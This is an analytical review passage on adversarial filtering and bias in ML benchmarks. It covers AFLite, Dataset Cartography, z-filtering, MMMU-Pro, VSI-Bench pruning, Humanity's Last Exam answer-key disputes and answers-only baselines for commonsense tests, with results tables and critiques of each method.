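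The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point fall, because training on a random subset of the same size lowers its score by only about four points. The drop in the hypothesis-only score, from 72.0% to 48.5%, is better evidence about cues. It shows that AFLite removed much of the label information in the hypotheses, without being given a list of cues such as "nobody" or sleeping people.

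It is harder to say how much is left. Guessing would score 33% if the three labels were equally common, but the filtered set has many more neutral pairs than contradictions. Always answering "neutral" would therefore score above 33%, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

RoBERTa lost 30 points after AFLite filtering, while the word-association and hypothesis-only baselines lost 13 and 24. Le Bras and colleagues suggest from this that AFLite may catch a wider class of biases than those baselines do. The comparison doesn't support that, because RoBERTa would also lose points if AFLite deleted questions that the model answers by understanding both sentences.

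The paper acknowledges that AFLite may have removed some genuinely easy examples. The main reason to think it did is that human accuracy, measured from the labels that SNLI's original annotators gave the validation pairs, fell by 10 points, nearly doubling the share of human errors. In one deleted pair, a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles," which is an easy but sound inference. AFLite had better reason to delete a pair in which a woman prepares to run on a treadmill and the hypothesis says she prepares to sleep on it, since "sleep" is one of SNLI's best-known signs of contradiction.

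AFLite kept a pair in which people throw tomatoes at each other and the hypothesis is that they are having a food fight, which takes some knowledge of the world to judge. In another pair it kept, a child kicks a football towards the goal, and the hypothesis "A player passing the ball in a soccer game" is labelled a contradiction, which I think is debatable.

Bad labels could account for much of the human decline. Swayamdipta and colleagues ran their automatic label check on SNLI as well as WinoGrande, and it flagged about 15,000 SNLI pairs. In a sample, they judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. That implies about 11,400 bad pairs among those flagged, which would make up about 12% of the 92,000 pairs AFLite kept if all of them survived the filtering. Nobody has counted how many did, but AFLite with RoBERTa's embeddings is likely to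 keep them because RoBERTa gives their official labels a low probability.

The researchers also used a single model to delete the most predictable pairs in one pass, leaving a dataset the same size as the full algorithm's. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on this dataset, against 62.6% on the one produced by the full algorithm, so repeated rounds make the dataset harder. The paper doesn't give the hypothesis-only score after the single pass, which would be needed to tell whether repeated rounds also make the dataset cleaner.

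### MultiNLI and QNLI

The same treatment with RoBERTa's embeddings gave similar results on MultiNLI and on QNLI, where the task is to say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. One version of the paper's results table has the names of these two datasets swapped. The paper's text gives RoBERTa 66.2% on filtered MultiNLI and 77.7% on filtered QNLI. Swayamdipta and colleagues confirm that assignment with their own RoBERTa scores on the unfiltered data, 90.2% for MultiNLI and 93.7% for QNLI. The corrected figures are:

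| Model | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after | QNLI, before | QNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.6% | 55.8% | 92.0% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa | 90.3% | 66.2% | 93.7% | 77.7% |
| BERT, partial input | 59.7% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 56.6% |
| RoBERTa, partial input | 60.3% | 44.4% | 63.9% | 59.4% |

The partial input is the hypothesis for MultiNLI and the candidate sentence for QNLI. On MultiNLI, filtering removed more than half of RoBERTa's partial-input margin over guessing. On QNLI, which has only two labels, filtering removed about a third of that margin, reducing it from about 14 points to 9, while RoBERTa's accuracy on full pairs fell 16 points. AFLite uses embeddings of the whole pair and doesn't specifically target pairs whose label can be predicted from one half. It seems to have deleted many QNLI pairs for other reasons.

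### Do the filtered models do better elsewhere?

To test models on questions from other sources, Le Bras and colleagues stopped the filter earlier, with 182,000 pairs left. They compared three RoBERTa models, one trained on all of SNLI, one on the filtered third and one on a random third. The scores are averages of five training runs, except for Adversarial NLI.

| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
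|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Diagnostics, logic | 57.8% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Diagnostics, sentence structure | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| Diagnostics, word meaning | 65.7% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
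| Stress tests, distraction | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 58.5% | – | 65.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 48.3% | – | 49.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 50.1% | – | 52.8% |

The large gains are on HANS, a 2019 test designed to detect when models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. For example, the premise might be "the cook near the waiter slept" and the hypothesis "the waiter slept". AFLite deleted many SNLI pairs with high word overlap, so it makes sense that the model relied less on overlap.

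However, the paper reports HANS scores only for the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, so a model that never answered "entailment" would score 100%. Filtering changed the balance of labels, and a model trained on fewer entailed pairs would give that answer less often. The effect on the scores may be small, because the published remark concerns the ratio of neutral pairs to contradictions, and HANS counts both as non-entailment. But the paper doesn't report what happened to the share of entailed pairs. Scores on HANS's entailed pairs would have shown whether the model had become less likely to answer "entailment" even when it was correct. Accuracy on those pairs could have fallen a long way, since Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, report that RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 99.8% on them and 56.5% on the rest.

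Compared with training on all of SNLI, filtering raised four of the seven diagnostic and stress-test results and lowered three, none by more than three points, and the average change was less than a tenth of a point. Matching the full dataset with a third of the pairs still has some value. The random third did clearly worse on logic and competence, though it did better on knowledge.

Over three rounds, crowd workers wrote hypotheses for Adversarial NLI that were meant to be difficult for models. The model trained on filtered SNLI scored 6.6 points higher than the one trained on all of SNLI in round 1, with smaller gains in the other rounds. Both models had further training on each round's data before the test, and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor results for a model trained on a random third of SNLI. The round 1 gain is probably real, but I think the 0.8-point gain in round 2 is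 weak evidence of an improvement.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet test began by training EfficientNet-B7, one of the best image classifiers of the time, from scratch on a fifth of the dataset. AFLite then used the model's embeddings to filter the other images until 40% of ImageNet was left. EfficientNet-B7 scored 63.5% when trained and tested on the filtered images, compared with 84.4% on all of ImageNet and 78.8% after training on a random 40%. ResNet-34, a smaller, older network, dropped from 78.4% to 46.9%.

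The remaining images are more varied. Those of the monarch butterfly include a cocoon, and those of the chickadee, a small bird, show it in unusual poses. They look like a fairer sample of each class, but the paper reports no human accuracy, so the filter may also have kept images that people would misclassify.

The out-of-distribution test was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite selected. The smaller EfficientNet-B5 scored 16.5%, 5.9% and 7.2%, respectively. AFLite therefore recovered only about a sixth of what B7 lost by giving up 60% of the data, so training on all of ImageNet is the better choice when it is available.

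The contrast with SNLI probably comes from pretraining. RoBERTa had already been pretrained on English text and needed SNLI mainly to learn the task, so it could do without most of the pairs. EfficientNet learned its visual features from ImageNet itself, so AFLite was removing images it needed for that.

### Ambiguous questions instead of unpredictable ones

AFLite is only one way to choose a training set. Another is Dataset Cartography, the method behind the "ambiguous" and "easy-to-learn" WinoGrande questions, which needs one ordinary training run on the full dataset. If pₑ is the probability that the model gives to a question's official answer after pass e of E, the question's confidence μ and variability σ are

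μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

σ = √( (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)² )

A hypothetical question with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.27. A question that the model gets wrong on every pass has low confidence and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call it "hard-to-learn". They compared training on the most ambiguous third of a dataset, the questions with the highest variability, with training on the hardest third.

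| Trained on | Winograd (from WinoGrande) | Diagnostics (from SNLI) | Diagnostics (from MultiNLI) | Adversarial SQuAD (from QNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.0% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| AFLite third | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| Hard-to-learn third | 87.2% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 87.6% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

Training on the ambiguous third of the data gave better results than training on all of it on all four tests. The direct comparison with AFLite is weak evidence, because the Winograd test had 424 questions and the one-point difference amounts to about four of them. The two diagnostics columns show the best of three runs, which makes small gains look larger. The result on Adversarial SQuAD, where misleading sentences surround the answer, is more reliable because the test has over 5,000 items and scores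 varied little between runs.

Ambiguous questions should work better than the ones AFLite selects, because AFLite tends to keep mislabelled ones. A model usually gives a wrong label consistently low probability during training, so a mislabelled question has low variability and falls outside the ambiguous third. To check that bad labels end up among the hard questions, the researchers flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model. Its confidence on those questions dropped.

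### Counting cues instead of training a filter

AFLite treats every predictable question as suspect. A narrower filter would delete a question only if it contains a feature that should not predict the answer. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, built one and called it z-filtering. Their features include single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise and the guess of a hypothesis-only BERT. If a feature occurs in n pairs, and a share p̂ of these have a given label, then

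z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

where p₀ is 1/3 for three labels. The score rises with the strength of the association and with the number of occurrences. Using the counts from Poliak and colleagues, "nobody" (52 occurrences, all contradictions) gets a z of about 10, while "sleeping" (108 occurrences, 88% contradictions) gets about 12. The more frequent word ranks higher although it is the weaker sign.

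The algorithm builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it uses the data accepted so far to find the 20 features with the highest z for each label. It then rejects any new pair that has one of these features and the matching label.

AFLite kept 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs. A BERT model trained on them scored 84.9% on the ordinary test, compared with 90.5% when trained on all the pairs. On the Hard questions, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, it scored 80.5%, compared with 80.3% for the full data. Removing three-quarters of the data therefore made almost no difference on the Hard questions, which matter most here. Without results for a random subset of the same size, we can't say how much the filter's selection made up for the lost data.

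Wu and colleagues got a real gain only when they replaced the pairs they had removed. They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, to write new pairs that avoided the listed features, and filtered those as well. With 928,000 pairs, BERT reached 82.8% on the Hard questions. When they cut the mixture to 549,000 pairs, SNLI's original size, BERT still reached 82.4%, so the larger quantity of data explains little of the improvement.

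The paper also lists AFLite at 59.6% on HANS, below a smaller RoBERTa trained on the new data (66.9%). That comparison is wrong because the 59.6% equals the average of the three HANS scores that Le Bras and colleagues published. Those three scores leave out the entailed pairs, whereas the other scores cover all of HANS. If the AFLite model got nearly all the entailed pairs right, its score on the whole test would be close to 80%.

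### The case for keeping the cues

Reif and Schwartz argue against filtering cues out of training data. They contend that filtered data still contain subtle cues, and that filtering only makes it harder to see how a model deals with them. They propose training on questions where the cues work and testing on questions where they fail, so that a model can succeed only by learning something other than the cues.

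The harshest of the three methods tested for dividing a dataset groups similar questions together and treats those whose label is in the minority within their group as counterexamples. On MultiNLI, a RoBERTa model trained on the full data scored 71.9% on the test counterexamples. Without counterexamples in training, its score fell to 50.5%, while removing the same number of examples at random did not lower it. On QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, the score fell from 73.5% to 31.3%. Accuracy on the ordinary tests dropped by only two to four points, so those tests would hardly have revealed the problem. On HANS's non-entailed pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

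Putting back a fifth of the counterexamples closed about half of the gap, which suggests that a filter like AFLite helps by raising their share of the training data. But a filter can't supply counterexamples that the data lack. When Reif and Schwartz selected the most ambiguous third of the cue-heavy MultiNLI set, the score rose only from 50.5% to 51.4%.

The proposal has a weakness as a test of models, because if every training example fits both the cue and the intended rule, nothing in the data indicates which one the model should learn. Reif and Schwartz reply that even biased examples contain information about the real task, and they don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose. Their second method is more doubtful because it uses hard-to-learn questions as counterexamples, and many such questions are mislabelled.

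Changing the model has made more difference than any of these ways of changing the data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on six difficult sets, including the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 65.9%, compared with 42.6% for RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI. The method closest to AFLite, replacing up to 500 pairs per label with ones GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, left that model's average almost unchanged, at 59.4%, although other ways of favouring complex examples did help. Gemini did best with no SNLI training, averaging 76.9%.

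## Filtering newer benchmarks against large language models

AFLite had to train its classifiers on thousands of labelled examples from each dataset. Large language models can answer many questions without such training, so some benchmark builders now put their questions to several models and drop those the models get right.

The significance of a right answer depends on how much of the question the model saw. If a model correctly answers a question about a picture without seeing the picture, the question probably doesn't test vision. But a model that saw everything may just have the ability that the test is meant to measure. The filters for HellaSwag, aNLI and WinoGrande all had the full question, which is why it was so hard to tell whether they had removed cues or merely easy questions.

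### Visual questions that don't need the picture

MMMU is a test of 11,500 college-level questions with images, taken from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. In one question, a figure shows a bacteriophage infection and the test-taker has to name its five stages in order. Llama 3 70B, which takes only text as input, correctly chose option A. It replied that it couldn't see the image but that A was probably right because that option gave the standard sequence.

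Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, removed such questions as follows:

1. Put each question to four open language models without the image. Make them answer even if they object that they need to see it.
2. Do this ten times per model. A model can "answer" a question if it is right more than five times.
3. Delete the question if at least three of the four models can answer it.
4. Draw 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 from each subject.
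5. Have experts drop questions with no clear connection to their image. They dropped 70, which left 1,730.

The repeated tries and the three-model rule guard against different kinds of lucky guessing. A model that guesses afresh on each of ten tries would be right more than five times on only about 2% of four-option questions. But a model that repeats its first guess would be right all ten times on 25% of them. Requiring three models to be right reduces the 25% to about 5%, if they guess independently.

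Yue and colleagues don't report how many questions the third step deleted. They made two other changes that lowered scores. Experts, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, increased the number of options from four to ten, and annotators made a second version of the test in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photo.

| | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Filtered, ten options | Filtered, screenshot |
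|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 60.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.8% | 42.8% | 29.5% | 18.7% |
| Experts (middle estimate) | 82.6% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |

The paper emphasises drops of 16.8 to 26.9 points, measured from MMMU to the average of the last two columns. Filtering was applied between the first column and the second, where GPT-4o lost 4.4 points and the 22 models lost between 1.6 and 9.2. These losses are only a rough measure of its effect, because the first column uses MMMU's validation set and there is no random sample of unfiltered questions for comparison.

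The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by another 10.7 points. About half of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten.

The expert scores are weaker evidence than they appear because no expert took the new test. Yue and colleagues estimated the scores from the experts' original answers to MMMU.

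### Training on the test set

Testing a model without training it on the benchmark shows which questions it can already answer without the picture or video, but not which ones it could learn to answer that way. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for questions that could be learned. VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor spaces, generates most of its questions from templates, and over half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, a test with still images, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 questions that include one.

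Their Test-set Stress-Test divides a benchmark's questions into five random parts. It fine-tunes a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and answers of four parts, has it answer the fifth without the images, and repeats this until every question has had its turn. Each question x gets a bias score s(x), the probability that the model gives to the right option. For questions with a numerical answer, the score measures how close the model came. Brown and colleagues also calculate

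Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

where s₀(x) is the same model's score before fine-tuning. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.70 to 0.72 on one question and from 0.25 to 0.70 on another (both invented). The first has the higher s, but the model could already answer it from pretraining. The second has the higher Δs, because the model learned a pattern from the other questions.

The table gives average scores without the images or videos. The gains come from unrounded scores.

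| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMMU shows the fewest signs of exploitable patterns, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Those answers must come mostly from knowledge, such as the stages of an infection, rather than from patterns in the test. However, MMMU's result depends on the measure, changing from −0.7 to +5.4 when right answers are counted instead of probabilities.

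MMStar's builders had already filtered it with text-only models, much as Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but fine-tuning raised its score on the VSI-Bench questions by 13.6 points. A filter that used only models that have not been fine-tuned would therefore have found little wrong with VSI-Bench.

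Models under evaluation can't train on the test's answers, but they can train on questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of what it learned evidently didn't require the video.

### Pruning compared with AFLite

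Brown and colleagues then used the scores to delete questions in a loop they call Iterative Bias Pruning, which derives directly from AFLite.

| Step | AFLite, as used for WinoGrande | Iterative Bias Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter sees | Embedding of the whole question | Text only, no image or video |
| Filter model | Linear classifiers | Fine-tuned language model, or a random forest on hand-made features |
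| Held-out predictions | From 64 random draws per round | One per question, from five parts |
| Score | Share of predictions that are right | s(x) or Δs(x) |
| Deletion | Up to 500 top scorers, none below 0.75 | A batch of top scorers |
| Next round | New classifiers, same embeddings | New scores for the remaining questions |
| Stop | Too few questions above 0.75, or too few left | Deletion budget spent, or no score above a threshold |

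A random forest combines many decision trees, and its features here include an object's average size in the training parts. The difference in the top row matters most, because AFLite can delete a question that a model answered correctly by understanding it, whereas a model that never sees the video can't have answered by looking. That model may still have used true knowledge. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm in their longest dimension and hardly vary, so anyone who knows dishwashers can estimate the size of one without seeing it. Such knowledge would count as common sense in PIQA, but it is a shortcut in a test of vision because it lets a model answer without the video.

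Brown and colleagues judged the pruning by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. On VSI-Bench, they compared the automatic loop with filters they had written by hand for each question type. The handwritten filters deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The results are for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 |
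| Random 54% deleted | 12.2–12.4 |
| Automatic loop within each question type, 54% deleted | 14.1–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters, 54% deleted | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters did better than the automatic loop, which counts against Le Bras and colleagues' argument for bottom-up filtering. Template questions suit hand-written filters because their patterns are few and simple enough for a person to write down. When the loop ranked all multiple-choice questions in one pool and all numerical questions in another, deleting 1,000 questions left the gap at 12.4, close to the result of random deletion.

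The hand-written filters lowered the model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Part of each drop may come from a reversed cue of the kind AFLite could leave in WinoGrande. The filters deleted objects close to the typical size for their kind, so the remaining objects are more often unusual in size, and a model that relies on typical sizes is wrong more often. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns, but they didn't repeat the stress test on the pruned set. The gap between the two scores widened substantially for only two of the seven models, the two with the highest scores without video.

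Deleting the 100 MMMU questions with the highest Δs moved the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 6.7 to 7.5 points. This is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions each, as would be expected if MMMU had few patterns to remove.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe its filter in *Humanity's Last Exam*. After an expert submitted a question, several leading models tried to answer it, given the full text and any image. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Scale AI lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 among the models.

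Experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The first public release had 3,000 questions, and the current version has 2,500.

The first scores were low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, but the screening rule would have produced low scores with almost any questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions to a single model that always gets 600 right, always gets 300 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. It scores 65% on the full set. Screening keeps only the questions the model missed, which are the 300 and about 50 of the 100. When the model takes the resulting test of 350 questions, it gets about 25 right, or 7%.

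Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design", and they attribute the few right answers to randomness in the models' output. The procedure is a reasonable way to find questions that models can't yet answer. But the starting score is a very poor measure of how far models were from experts. The filter also did not test for cues, since it would have rejected a sound question that o1 solved by good reasoning just as readily as one whose wording gave away the answer.

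Later scores are more informative because the questions no longer depend on the model being tested. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second on HLE-Diamond, apparently a selected part of the exam. Its text gives no scores for either. Some of the rise could come from models having seen the public questions, and Scale Labs keeps a private set to check for that.

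### Disputes over the answer key

Like AFLite, this kind of screening tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) treat unanimous disagreement between models and the key as a sign of a bad label. HLE accepted exact-answer questions only if every model tested disagreed with the key, so it relied heavily on human reviewers to catch wrong keys. The reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

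In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

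Phan and colleagues responded with their own review. Experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how many experts have to object, and even 18% is high for an exam. The team also started HLE-Rolling, a version that it can keep revising.

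Physics benchmarks have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well AI monitors can judge physics solutions, closely reviewed 99 text-only, multi-step reasoning questions and found that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of them.

If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. Wrong keys could then account for up to a third of the 44.5 points that Claude Fable 5 lost. A score well above 85% would give reason to suspect that a model had memorised the key.

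### Easy questions that a model once got wrong

A full-input filter doesn't have to produce low scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A question qualified if at least one model got it wrong at least once. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

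That filter is very lenient, since one wrong answer in 20 tries is enough for a question to qualify. If each model answered a question correctly 97% of the time, the question would still have a 46% chance of qualifying. HLE's rule required nearly every model to fail. The scores reflect this difference, with the five best models on the new test getting 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try.

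To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues expanded the qualifying questions into families of four closely related prompts, 544 prompts in all. They counted a family as reliably solved only if a model succeeded on all the variants across repeated runs. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The filter probably makes models look somewhat less reliable than they are on simple tasks in general, because it excluded every question that all five models answered correctly four times in a row.

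Little of the test covers common sense. Its category for commonsense and physical reasoning has 16 prompts in four families, and 73% of the models' wrong answers were on visual perception. SoMBench, the 2026 filtered test of social scenarios, is a closer successor to the commonsense tests of 2018 to 2020.

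## Whether models can still answer without the question

The filters for MMMU-Pro and VSI-Bench hid the picture or video from the model. The equivalent check for a commonsense test hides the question and any accompanying story, leaving only the answers. In one Social IQa question, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the test-taker has to describe Tracy. Without the story, nothing in the options "giving", "selfish" and "very generous" should favour the official answer, "very generous". If a model still beats guessing over thousands of such questions, the answers must contain some information about which one is right. That information may be a spurious cue or something the test was meant to measure.

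### Results across the tests

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021), Hoffmann, Li and colleagues ran this check on four of the tests, using DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher without fine-tuning. They scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, once with the question before it and once without. For WinoGrande, the "answer" was the text from the blank onwards. They also found that always picking the longest answer did about as well as guessing on all four.

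Fine-tuning a model on the answers alone is a tougher check, because the model can learn patterns specific to one dataset. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) did this with RoBERTa-Large and COMET(BART), a language model further trained on a later edition of ATOMIC. Its tests included PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which were built without adversarial filtering. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) trained Google's T5-Large on HellaSwag's endings and also gave Llama 2 70B ten solved HellaSwag examples without their contexts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HellaSwag's endings too.

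Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *BenchMarker*, an audit of 12 multiple-choice datasets. They showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the options from up to 1,000 questions per dataset and took a majority vote. The table also includes the earlier results for SWAG, aNLI and BERT on Social IQa.

| Test (chance) | Model | Answers only | Full question |
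|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (25%) | BERT, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 86.7% |
| HellaSwag (25%) | Gopher | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | 58.5% | – |
| | T5-Large, fine-tuned | 72.1% | – |
| | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 87% | – |
| | Vote of three models | 84% | – |
| PIQA (50%) | Gopher | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| | Vote of three models | 88% | – |
| aNLI (50%) | BERT, fine-tuned | 59.5% | 68.6% |
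| Social IQa (33%) | Gopher | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| | Vote of three models | 52% | – |
| WinoGrande (50%) | Gopher | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (20%) | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 21.8% | 73.8% |
| | Vote of three models | 14% | – |

Without the question, Gopher kept 76% of its margin over guessing on PIQA, 59% on HellaSwag, 18% on Social IQa and 4% on WinoGrande. Small differences between studies mean little, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that changing the prompt format and scoring method could move Gopher's results by as much as 19%.

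The source of the wrong answers fits this order better than the strength of the filter does. HellaSwag's builders retrained BERT-Large in every round of filtering, yet its endings alone reveal a great deal about the right answer, while the options in the unfiltered CommonsenseQA reveal almost nothing. A language model wrote the wrong answers for SWAG and HellaSwag, and people made those for PIQA and aNLI by changing good answers to make them wrong. Social IQa borrowed many of its wrong answers from other questions, and WinoGrande's writers produced sentences in pairs, with each option correct in one of the two. Balepur and colleagues make a similar point about HellaSwag, the only one of their three datasets to combine human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones. They advise builders to produce all the options in the same way.

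The results also depend on whether the model was trained on the dataset. Given only Social IQa's answers, a fine-tuned BERT-Large beat Gopher by nine points, although Gopher has about 800 times as many parameters. Some of the cues are evidently specific to Social IQa, so a model has to see many of its examples to learn them.

Larger models score higher on some tests even when given only the answer choices. The answers-only score rose from 25.8% to 57.0% on HellaSwag and from 60.2% to 73.2% on PIQA between the smallest model in the Gopher family, with 44 million parameters, and Gopher itself. It hardly changed on the other two tests. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at exploiting surface cues, and they propose measuring common sense by the gap between scores with and without the question. On PIQA, that gap was only 7.3 points for Gopher. But larger models also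 contain more knowledge about the world, and subtracting the answers-only score discounts that knowledge too.

### Answers that are wrong whatever the question

In PIQA's question about the outdoor pillow, a reader who never sees the goal can still choose the trash bag over the tin can, because a tin can neither inflates nor ties shut. PIQA is supposed to test this sort of physical fact.

Branco and colleagues rejected this explanation. They say that PIQA's wrong solutions are not blatantly nonsensical on their own, but they give no measurement of this. They also searched for ordinary cues using Niven and Kao's coverage and productivity measures, and found no words common and predictive enough to explain the score of 73.5%. This is some evidence that the model used knowledge, though a fine-tuned model could still have learned subtler patterns. Asking people to choose between the solutions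 without seeing the goal would help settle the matter, because people who do as well as RoBERTa are unlikely to be using quirks of the dataset.

Memorisation explains little of RoBERTa's score. About 13% of the PIQA questions shared a run of eight words with the text used to pretrain the models. Given the full question, RoBERTa scored 83.5% on those and 78.9% on the rest. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the three newest models' combined score of 88%, because PIQA's validation answers have been public for years.

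Branco and colleagues also attacked the models by replacing words with near-synonyms until the answer changed. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 49 points on PIQA and by 20 on CommonsenseQA, which they take as a sign that it had learned shortcuts on PIQA. However, PIQA's solutions are much longer than CommonsenseQA's answers, so an attacker has more words to try. The solutions to a PIQA question also often differ by a single word, and replacing it can change which solution is right.

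Another of their experiments, however, suggests that training on PIQA does not teach a model to ignore the question. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on PIQA and tested it on CommonsenseQA without further training. It scored 55.2%, where guessing would score 20%. CommonsenseQA's answers are almost useless on their own, even to a model trained on them, so the PIQA-trained model must have been using the questions. This agrees with the earlier finding that inference models trained on data full of cues still respond when an edit to the context reverses the right label. The transfer was uneven, though. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the same model scored 23.0%, slightly below chance.

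### Working out the missing question

A model may also be able to infer the question from the answers. Four endings about a wet dog and a bucket make it fairly clear what was happening before. To test this, Balepur and colleagues had four models write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On HellaSwag, three of the four did better when they wrote a question first than when they chose an option directly. The researchers checked Llama 2's invented questions by hand only on ARC. Of 43 answerable questions that led it to the right option, 42% had the same meaning as the original.

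They also tested for memorised answers by blanking out the options, or making all four the same, and asking for the letter of the correct one. The models did no better, or barely better, than a baseline that always gives the most common letter. This rules out memorisation of the letters, though a model could have memorised the text of an answer without its position.

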